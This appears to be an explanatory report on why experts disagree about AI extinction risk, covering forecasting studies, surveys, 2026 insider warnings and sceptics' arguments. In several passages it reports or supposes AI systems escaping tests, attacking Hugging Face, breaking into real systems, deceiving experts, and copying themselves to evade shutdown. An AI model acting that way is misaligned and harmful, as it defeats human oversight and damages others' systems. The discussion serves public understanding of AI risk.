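Blake gave a "yes" a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22%. Weighting the gap after a "yes" by 22% and the gap after a "no" by 78% gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the expected reduction at 5.35%. By either measure, the answer to the most informative question would be expected to close about a twentieth of the gap.

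If METR does find these abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael would widen, because Yael's estimate would rise by more than seven percentage points and Blake's would hardly change. The gap would narrow if several years passed without such a finding, because Yael would then become less worried. The median sceptic would respond to the finding more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance of happening.

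The effect is also small for a mathematical reason. A consistent person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance that they will be putting it at 1% or above in 2030. So sceptics with very low estimates must expect to stay sceptics, whatever questions anyone asks them.

Some of the most discussed questions were useless as cruxes. Neither fast economic growth in the United States by 2030 nor a legal requirement to test AI systems before release would change the median participant's estimate on either side. Each side cared most about whether people who reason as they do had changed their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who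 answered this question wouldn't change theirs. One of them said these researchers' reasoning didn't persuade him now, so he had no obvious reason to follow them later.

The 5% figure needs a good deal of caution. Nobody asked what would happen if several surprising things came true together, so it isn't a limit on what events by 2030 could settle. People also seem to be poor judges of what would change their minds. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant said that two AI-caused disasters with growing death tolls would raise the risk to 37%. After thinking about nearly the same question for about an hour, the median concerned participant said 17%, which was lower than the estimate if no such disasters occurred. Several concerned participants also expected policy changes to make little difference, but then lowered their estimates during the project because of policy news.

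### The same dangers on a different timetable

The two groups agreed much more about the longer term. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. So the typical sceptic here, unlike LeCun, was not sceptical because of doubts about how far AI would advance this century.

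Concerned and sceptical participants disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks to still need people, and thought machines would take much longer to master the physical world than text. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

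The researchers also asked about a wider group of bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

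(Medians don't have to add up, and the sceptics' don't.)

The last row may suggest more agreement than there is, because nobody can forecast the year 3023 and part of the agreement comes from adding misery and partial collapse to extinction. But the table shows that these sceptics didn't think AI was safe, and one of them said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The concerned and the sceptics disagree far more about whether an AI will intentionally wipe out humanity before 2100 than about whether people will deliberately use AI to do so. The median probability estimates for an AI acting on its own intent were 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the sceptics, a factor of 600. For people using AI, they were 0.5% and 0.03%, a factor of about 17. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether machines will have dangerous goals and whether they could act on them soon.

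### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues think that equally careful people who have read the same arguments disagree about the risk partly because their worldviews differ in ways that have little to do with AI. The sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about it usually turn out to be wrong. The concerned start from the fact that many other large animals died out after humans arrived. Both groups accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics think it is the claim that humanity will die out after hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned think it is the claim that humanity will survive alongside something smarter than itself.

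A concerned participant called Teshi (another alias) described how this leads to different probabilities. Sceptics assume success by default and list everything that must go wrong for people to die out, while the concerned assume failure and list everything that must go right for people to survive. Suppose each list has five items and each item has a 70% chance, given the ones before it. All five then happen together about 17% of the time. The sceptics' list gives a 17% chance of extinction, while the other list gives a 17% chance of survival, and so an 83% chance of extinction. More evidence about any one item narrows this gap only a little, because the gap comes from the choice of list.

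The evidence for the worldview explanation is weaker than for the other three. The researchers didn't set out to measure worldviews, and inferred them from what participants wrote and from each group's trust in its own kind of expert. They say they don't know why some people prefer chains of theory and others prefer historical comparison, but mention training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons. This explanation fits the results better than the others, but "worldview" may just be a label for whatever disagreement the others don't explain.

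### Does learning about AI risk make people worry?

Twenty-two hand-picked people can't show how the wider field divides, but Field found a comparable split in his survey of AI experts, who were mostly academics, with no more than about ten safety researchers. People who expected future AIs to be tools without their own goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn a badly behaved AI off. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. People with the opposing view, AI as an "uncontrollable agent", think that advanced systems develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

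The experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (it means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

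Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who is already worried about AI has a reason to read papers on how to control it. The few safety researchers in the sample, who know the vocabulary and are worried, could produce part of the correlation by themselves.

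If ignorance keeps concern low, teaching people the arguments should raise it, but teaching should change little if people learn the arguments because they are already concerned. Field's survey included a small test of this. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings did no better than the news article. The test was weak, though, because people learn little about a field from a text that takes under five minutes to read, and only 87 of the 111 participants reached the final part.

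The adversarial collaboration involved much more exposure to the subject. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it, more than twice as long as their opponents, and their final estimate of the risk was 0.12%, so ignorance can't explain why people like them disagree.

Some people may disagree partly because they have barely encountered the arguments. The best evidence comes from a Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares presented the case for extinction for 13 minutes and then discussed objections for 35 minutes with his host, the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after. They estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the change, because people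 chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers became more worried, as the ignorance reading predicts, and people who already knew the arguments changed less. Only two of the ten experts changed their estimates, but ten people are too few to show that knowledge lowers concern. However, before the event, people who knew more about the subject didn't give higher estimates than people who knew less. That fits neither reading of Field's link, presumably because this self-selected audience was mostly worried already, whatever they had read.

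The study also had no comparison group, it measured opinions only minutes after the talk, and Soares is one of its two authors. A good talk on the opposite side might well have moved the same newcomers the other way. So the Harvard result is evidence that people new to the question can be persuaded, but not that the newly persuaded are right.

Together, the studies suggest that ignorance explains some of the low concern among researchers who have never looked into extinction risk from AI, but very little of the disagreement among those who have.

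### Have events begun to settle anything?

Some forecasts have already resolved, but the results haven't brought the sides together. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The experts' forecast was closer, which is slight evidence in favour of their judgement about AI progress. But neither side thought success in mathematics would change its view of the risk much. In 2023 the median sceptic put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned said such success would make them slightly less worried.

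Hinton and LeCun drew different conclusions from the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Hinton saw agents conspiring to deceive people, while LeCun saw a badly built sandbox. They disagreed even though the incident looks like a better test of their views, since the sceptics had asked for real demonstrations instead of theory.

Rosenberg and colleagues anticipated this kind of split, warning that someone who already considers AI dangerous will imagine an alarming version of "an AI resists being shut down", while someone who doesn't will imagine one that only technically meets the definition. People's existing views also shape how they interpret events that have already happened.

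Three of the 2023 questions come close to describing the incident, though none matches it exactly. Participants said in advance how each would change their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100.

| What happens by 2030 | Sceptics, if yes / if no | Concerned, if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power, for example by hacking | 0.20% / 0.12% | 30% / 18% |
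| A leading model shows that it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | 0.22% / 0.10% | 18% / 21% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |

It is debatable whether the attack counts as a "yes" to the first or second question. It doesn't settle the third, because breaking into a company's computers is only part of what an AI would need to do to survive on its own against people trying to shut it down. If it counts for either of the first two, the median sceptic's estimate becomes about 0.2%, or one in 500. Even a lethal cyberattack might not raise that estimate further. Another question was about cyberattacks, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes as including a breach that kills or injures at least a hundred people. A "yes" to that question would have put the median sceptic at 0.12%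 and left the median concerned participant's estimate unchanged.

An imaginary sceptic shows why the estimates move so little. She gives a 90% chance that AI surpasses humans by 2100, a 5% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 2% chance that everyone dies if they do. Her overall estimates are therefore 4.5% for loss of control and 0.09% for extinction. If the attack shocks her into raising the 5% figure to 15%, both estimates triple, but loss of control rises by nine percentage points, to 13.5%, while extinction rises by only 0.18 points, to 0.27%.

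The attack is evidence about her middle figure, since it shows that a leading developer failed to contain its own agents and that they did something nobody wanted. It is almost no evidence about whether an AI could kill several billion people, or would have any reason to. The Institute's sceptics had separate doubts about that. They gave a 1% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, about eight times their final estimate for existential catastrophe. The concerned group put that chance at 32%, so doubts about whether AI would kill the last survivors explain only a small part of the gap between the groups.

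Of the events the researchers asked about, a pair of incidents in which AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people would have raised the median sceptic's risk estimate the most, to 1.3%. The median sceptic gave this a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030.

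## How much weight do warnings from people inside the AI companies deserve?

Surveys mostly leave out the staff of the companies that build frontier AI, but in the summer and autumn of 2026 many of them gave their own views. Several said that AI might kill everyone and that nobody yet had a plan to prevent it. How much these warnings should worry an outsider depends mainly on whether insiders would have said the same thing if the risk were small.

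### What insiders said in 2026

In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill.

Two years later, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" drew far more signatures. It was published on 28 July 2026, soon after the news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and warned of a "real risk" that AI development would speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). By the next day the count was 1,224,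 and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. They didn't mention extinction. Some newspapers wrongly reported that they wanted the slowdown itself. Thezvi supports the letter and thinks it is deliberately vague, so that people who disagreed about the danger could all sign.

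On 6 September Pachocki wrote that racing ahead no matter what seems absurd to anyone who understands what is at stake, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in a thread quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but believed they must build it first because nobody else would act responsibly.

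Colleagues and former colleagues soon agreed with him in public, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine such posts, including his own. On 12 September Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that spending more on safety was no longer enough and that companies must improve their models more slowly. His two reasons were the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build better AI, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. On 28 September Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others published a paper on the pace of AI progress.

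Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do and what drives them, released filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had filmed ten more interviews that it had not yet published. Its staff found people through their own contacts. According to the Czech technology site Smartmania, Palisade admits that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams were over-represented. We can learn from the interviews what some insiders think, but not how many others agree.

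The insiders' statements differ in what they predict and by when:

| Who | What they said | Deadline | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic | The people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone; no probability | End of the decade | Not from current models |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% that AI kills all humans | Next decade | From future superintelligence; risk from present models "low" |
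| Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Developers believe AI "could" cause extinction or something similarly bad; no probability | "Next few years" | None |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | "Meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Some chance that things go wrong", but "not all that high" | None | Very low with careful development, higher in an unchecked race |
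| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% that humanity dies out | None | None |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% that humanity dies out | None | None |

Marks's statement comes from International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, and Christiano's from Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Amodei made his in a CNN interview quoted in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?*. Irving and Nanda spoke to Palisade. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Nanda calling his own figure "ridiculously high". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the nine people on Zeteo's list, said he didn't know what his probability of literal extinction was.

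Hubinger and Nanda both said 10%, but Hubinger's claim is stronger because it covers only ten years. It was his personal estimate, although the summary at the top of The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes it to Anthropic. In its August assessment, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe low, with less confidence than before. That doesn't contradict Hubinger, because he is worried about systems that don't exist yet.

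### What insiders can see

Insiders are the best witnesses to some parts of the argument. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, commented when he signed the July letter that AI models do more of his team's work every month and have significantly sped up progress. His comment appears in the copy of the signatures in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Outsiders can't watch this change in the team's work. Hubinger would also know if Anthropic had a plan for aligning superintelligence, so his word that it has none is strong evidence.

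Outsiders also often have to rely on a company's own account of its failures. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during three tests, and described the incidents mainly as operational failures. In September it found a fourth and put more of the blame on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness, as Hall recounts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Anyone inside the company could have formed their own view of the first three incidents before the public knew about them.

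But nobody inside these companies has seen a superintelligence, or an AI that could kill everyone. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever better successors with little human help. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that improving parts of an AI under human direction is radically different from a process that keeps itself going. He may be wrong about what comes next. But Joseph has seen improvement under human direction, and Hubinger fears the self-sustaining kind, so even a well-informed insider has to extrapolate.

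Marks wrote that "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," which may be a sign that private knowledge matters. We would expect this pattern if senior people see more of the evidence and the evidence is alarming. But Anthropic's founders and early staff set out to build a company around safety, so senior employees there may also have been more worried when they joined. Marks's claim is also one employee's impression rather than a survey result.

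Insiders also sometimes make sacrifices to give warnings, and people seldom do that for claims they don't believe. Coxon gave up his job. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, said he would burn his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance that humanity survives. Zeteo asked whether he would still do so once the company's planned stock market listing had made the shares valuable. The question is fair, because nobody can accept Thomas's offer, so he gave up nothing by making it.

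A third reason to listen is that employees of rival companies agree. The July signatories worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies, though thezvi noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was missing. They agreed that the world needs a way to slow down AI development. Competitors can want that for different reasons, including that none of them would lose its place in the race if they all slowed down together, so their agreement is much weaker evidence about the probability of extinction.

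### Why insiders might be wrong, or biased

Self-selection affects the companies' staff as it affects the surveys. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that he had dedicated his career to AI safety because he believed highly capable AI could go very well or very badly, so his belief came before the job. Others join out of something closer to reverence. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI transforms everything, and that he had been waiting for it his whole life, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). People drawn to the work by either fear or reverence assume that AI will become enormously powerful.

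Once hired, employees share a culture. Jasmine Sun has held long, off-the-record interviews with researchers at these companies. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* describes a widespread belief among them that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone does. Coxon told Wired that colleagues at Anthropic spoke of the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". Colleagues can adopt a phrase like that because the evidence supports it or because they hear it from each other, and an outsider can't easily tell which. Amodei seems to see the danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warned against thinking about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way".

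Critics also suspect that the alarm is good for business. Both Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, said some of the messages could be "PR and marketing". In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) describes existential risk as Anthropic's real marketing and Amodei's proposed slowdown as a way to keep competitors out.

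Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be stupid anyway. His second point is the most persuasive, because the leaders had no product to promote when they first gave the warnings. But the same history that suggests they are sincere also means that nothing they saw inside the companies caused their worry, so their warnings tell us less about what is in the laboratory today. Pachocki's and Coxon's concern about the speed of recent progress is more informative, because it responds to something new.

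Whether Amodei's proposal would protect the leading AI companies from competition depends on the details. A cap on the most capable models would hurt the leaders by giving weaker competitors time to catch up. Expensive inspections that every developer must pay for would favor large companies over small ones.

The last objection concerns expertise. Coxon's thread is partly about politics, including whether American companies could agree on a slower pace and whether a global race is avoidable, and working on pretraining doesn't teach anyone to answer those questions. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a different complaint from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, that Coxon had reached a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job". This overlooks Coxon's years at OpenAI, but if six weeks is right, he is a less reliable guide to Anthropic in particular.

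These objections apply very differently to Coxon and Amodei. Coxon called his former employer irresponsible and left, so he can hardly be accused of marketing. He also had less professional reason than Hubinger or Nanda to find the danger large, because he wasn't on a safety team, whose importance grows with the danger. He could still have absorbed his colleagues' fears, and he could be a poor judge of politics. He also gained an enormous audience, with 169 million views of his first post by mid-September. Alex Turner, who backed Coxon's account, left Google DeepMind over "killer drones", according to Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*, so only his post, not his departure, is testimony about extinction.

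The charge of self-interest is much more serious against a chief executive. Amodei asks for a slowdown while his company, Anthropic, keeps building AI. In February it removed a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks, arguing that pausing alone would leave the industry to less cautious rivals. That may be true, but a company that didn't want to stop would also say it. According to Smartmania, Irving told Reuters that the companies could stop on their own and that they exaggerate how far this is a pure coordination problem. But Amodei's public estimate is milder than those of his own staff, which is odd if he is trying to profit from fear.

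The researchers who have stayed fall somewhere in between. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind gave good advice about people in her position when she told Palisade that viewers should certainly distrust what she says because the laboratory pays her (Punto Informatico, *Superintelligenza artificiale*).

### Insiders who are less worried

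Most employees of these companies have said nothing in public. According to a count that thezvi quotes, the July signatories made up 9.8% of the people who list Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn, 3.3% at OpenAI, 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, and 4% overall. The other 96% aren't necessarily sceptics, since many work in sales or recruitment, some never saw the letter, and speaking out can damage a career. But Coxon was wrong to say that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone, because nobody has asked most of them.

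Some signatories are fairly calm. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely but the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he firmly opposes regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage.

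Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. His post is better described as doubt, though Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) lists it among the warnings. The post is also more informative than a stronger statement from someone who has been worried for ten years, because Clark changed his mind.

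Access to the most advanced systems evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same conclusion. Coxon himself says that many people at OpenAI haven't taken the stakes to heart. He means it as a criticism, but they presumably see the same models as their worried colleagues. LeCun, who was an insider at Meta, isn't worried about extinction.

### Goldman's five tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a layperson who can't judge a subject directly can reasonably choose between experts who disagree about it. He suggested looking at five kinds of evidence, given here for Hubinger and LeCun.

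A layperson who can't follow the technical reasoning can still see which experts answer objections and which ignore them. This test doesn't settle much here, since neither side won the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate.

Well-known researchers agree with each man. Goldman warned against judging only by the number of supporters, because a hundred followers who believe whatever their leader believes add nothing to the leader's own opinion.

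LeCun has a Turing Award, and Hubinger works full time on the problem they disagree about. Neither has qualifications in how societies respond to a crisis.

Hubinger's employer might profit from seeming both powerful and responsible, although it surely doesn't welcome his statement that it has no plan. LeCun is promoting a different kind of AI, so he has a professional stake in the view that today's systems won't get much further.

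Goldman thought an expert's **track record** could be especially useful, because a layperson who can't calculate an eclipse can still check whether it happens. Laypeople can't check warnings of extinction this way. If the world is still here in 2036, that will hardly count against Hubinger, since someone who gives a 10% chance of disaster thinks survival is 90% likely.

Shorter-term forecasts would be a better test. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that by the end of 2027 things "could be out of control already". According to Trent, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. But both men said "could", so neither will be clearly wrong if nothing happens. Insiders who want outsiders to trust their judgement about 2036 would do well to publish exact probabilities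 for 2027.

Goldman's tests therefore help us weigh individual claims, though they don't show which side to trust overall. Hubinger does well on most of the tests when he says that Anthropic has no plan, but much less well when he estimates the probability of extinction.

### How far should a warning move an outsider?

Bayes' theorem gives a way to calculate how much a warning should change someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose an outsider starts with a 1% probability that AI is on course to kill everyone, and then a senior researcher resigns with a public warning. The outsider thinks the chance of such a warning was 60% if AI is on that course and 20% if it isn't, since worried people and a worried culture will produce some warnings anyway. The warning is then three times as likely if AI is on that course as it is otherwise.

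In 1,000 worlds that look the same to this outsider, the risk would be real in 10, and insiders would give a warning in 6 of those. They would also give a warning in 198 of the 990 worlds where the risk isn't real. The risk is real in only 6 of the 204 worlds with a warning, so a warning raises the probability from 1% to about 3% and is still probably a false alarm.

More warnings can change this a great deal, but only if they are independent. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each independent warning multiplies them by three.

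| Warnings | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the risk is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% |
| One | 3 | 2.9% |
| Ten, fully independent | 59,049 | 99.8% |
| Ten, where nine only repeat the first | 3 | 2.9% |
| Ten, where each of the other nine adds a little (a factor of 1.1) | 7.1 | 6.7% |

The warnings of 2026 are much closer to the last two rows than to the third. Coxon, Hubinger, Nanda and Phuong had all signed the same letter in July. Hubinger and several others spoke up in reply to Coxon, and Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what his colleagues believe. When a colleague confirms it, an outsider who counts both has counted one opinion twice. Even Hinton and Bengio, who don't work for an AI company, now write papers with people who do.

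The insiders don't seem to treat each other's opinions as independent evidence either. Hubinger knows what many of his colleagues think. If he counted each opinion as new evidence, he should be nearly certain of disaster by now, but he puts the chance at "more than 10%".

Silence from insiders is evidence too. In the example, the chance that a researcher gives no warning is 40% if the risk is real and 80% if it isn't, so silence halves the odds that the risk is real. One researcher's warning and another's silence together multiply those odds by only 1.5. Silence counts this much only if the researcher would have felt free to speak, and the 2024 letter about confidentiality agreements is a reason to think that many didn't.

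The factor of three is invented, and much of the public argument about Coxon was in effect about how large it should be. Someone who thinks insiders would sound the alarm whatever they saw should use a number close to one, and then even many warnings would barely change their estimate. Someone who thinks researchers rarely give up a well-paid job without good reason might use ten, and then a single resignation would raise a 1% estimate to about 9%.

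### Two earlier warnings

Insiders in other fields have also warned of disaster. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US government issued its own guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as evidence grew that the experiments were safer than feared. In 2008 Berg wrote that scientists had done countless such experiments without a reported incident.

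The second warning came on the evening of 27 January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They believed the cold would make the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints too stiff to work. Hot gas had leaked past the seals on the coldest launch so far, at 12°C, and the forecast was now around freezing. The evidence wasn't conclusive, because gas had also leaked on a warm day. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

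The interests test wouldn't have distinguished these two cases, because Berg and his colleagues were holding up their own research and Thiokol's engineers were contradicting their company's most important customer. All of them were sincere and knew their subject. The main difference was their evidence. The engineers had examined seals from earlier flights, while the biologists had identified a plausible way for things to go wrong but had no example of it.

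By that standard, insiders' warnings about AI agents that escape from tests are like the engineers' warning, because such escapes have happened and people have studied them. Their warnings about extinction are more like Berg's. Those warnings could still be true, but an outsider can't give them as much weight as the warnings about escapes, even when the same person gives both.

The Challenger accident also gives a reason to take seriously the people who work most closely on a technology. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated it, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were far closer. If Marks is right, the most senior people in AI are the most worried, the reverse of the pattern at NASA. The NASA managers' low estimate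 suited their launch schedule, but it is harder to see how a high estimate of extinction risk would suit an AI company's.

Two cases can't show how often insiders are right. People remember the Challenger engineers because the shuttle was destroyed, but few remember engineers who objected to launches that went well. Nobody has counted those objections, so an outsider can only guess whether a warning should raise their estimate of the risk by a factor of three, ten, or hardly more than one.

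## What is the sceptics' case against the risk itself?

Outsiders who can't tell how far to trust the insiders can judge the arguments instead. The sceptics have several good ones, though those claiming that AI would soon stop improving look far weaker than they did in 2023. The argument that a very capable AI would still lack power over the world has weakened less.

### How far can today's methods go?

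Yann LeCun once supported his doubts about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, with examples that anyone could test. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object moves too, but LeCun thought that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about two years, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

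In 2023 he also argued mathematically that long chains of reasoning should almost always fail. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back on course. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% and an answer of 10,000 tokens, that is about 1 in 22,000.

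The formula is right, but models can recover from mistakes. Zvi reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of heavy computing per question. Mathematicians are still checking the proofs, but even Klainerman, who calls the release hostile, accepts that many of the results are correct. A model could hardly work for that long if every mistake ruined the answer, so it presumably catches some of its errors or abandons attempts that fail.

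LeCun now makes a narrower complaint, that AI only reproduces existing knowledge except in mathematics and software. A computer can often check a proof or run a program, which gives a model quick and reliable feedback that most real-world tasks lack. So this part of his argument still holds, as does his point that models trained mainly on text have a poor grasp of physical surroundings. Klainerman instead distinguishes solving a problem from inventing the concepts that explain it. Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions, which transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI's results so far don't show that it can do what Galois did.

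Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", which is hard to defend as a description of the four years that followed. His complaint that these systems are unreliable has held up better. Even some people who expect superintelligence soon accept it for the near future. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) lists predictions that Kapoor shares with AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. One is that, until at least 2029, AI will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks and remain unsuitable for work that demands high assurance.

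Marcus's disagreement with the alarmed insiders now seems to be largely about timing. He thinks Jacob Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do "anytime soon", according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*. Marcus also said it was plausible that people at the leading companies think the way Coxon describes. The site stretches this a little when it concludes that he finds the warning of extinction itself "not implausible".

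Many researchers share the doubt about current methods. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question didn't cover new methods, which the companies are also looking for.

An AI may also become dangerous before it matches humans at everything. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a paper by philosophers, criticises the idea that AI advances in a straight line from narrow skills to human level and then to superintelligence. It discusses "savant" systems, which are superhuman at some things and far below human ability at others. This supports the sceptics' complaint that "human-level AI" is a misleading milestone. It is less reassuring about safety, because a system that is superhuman at hacking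 but bad at housework might do great damage even if nobody had declared it an AGI.

### Does capability bring power?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. Their case doesn't depend on AI reaching a limit. They describe a world in which AI is "far more advanced than it is today" and people and organisations are still in control.

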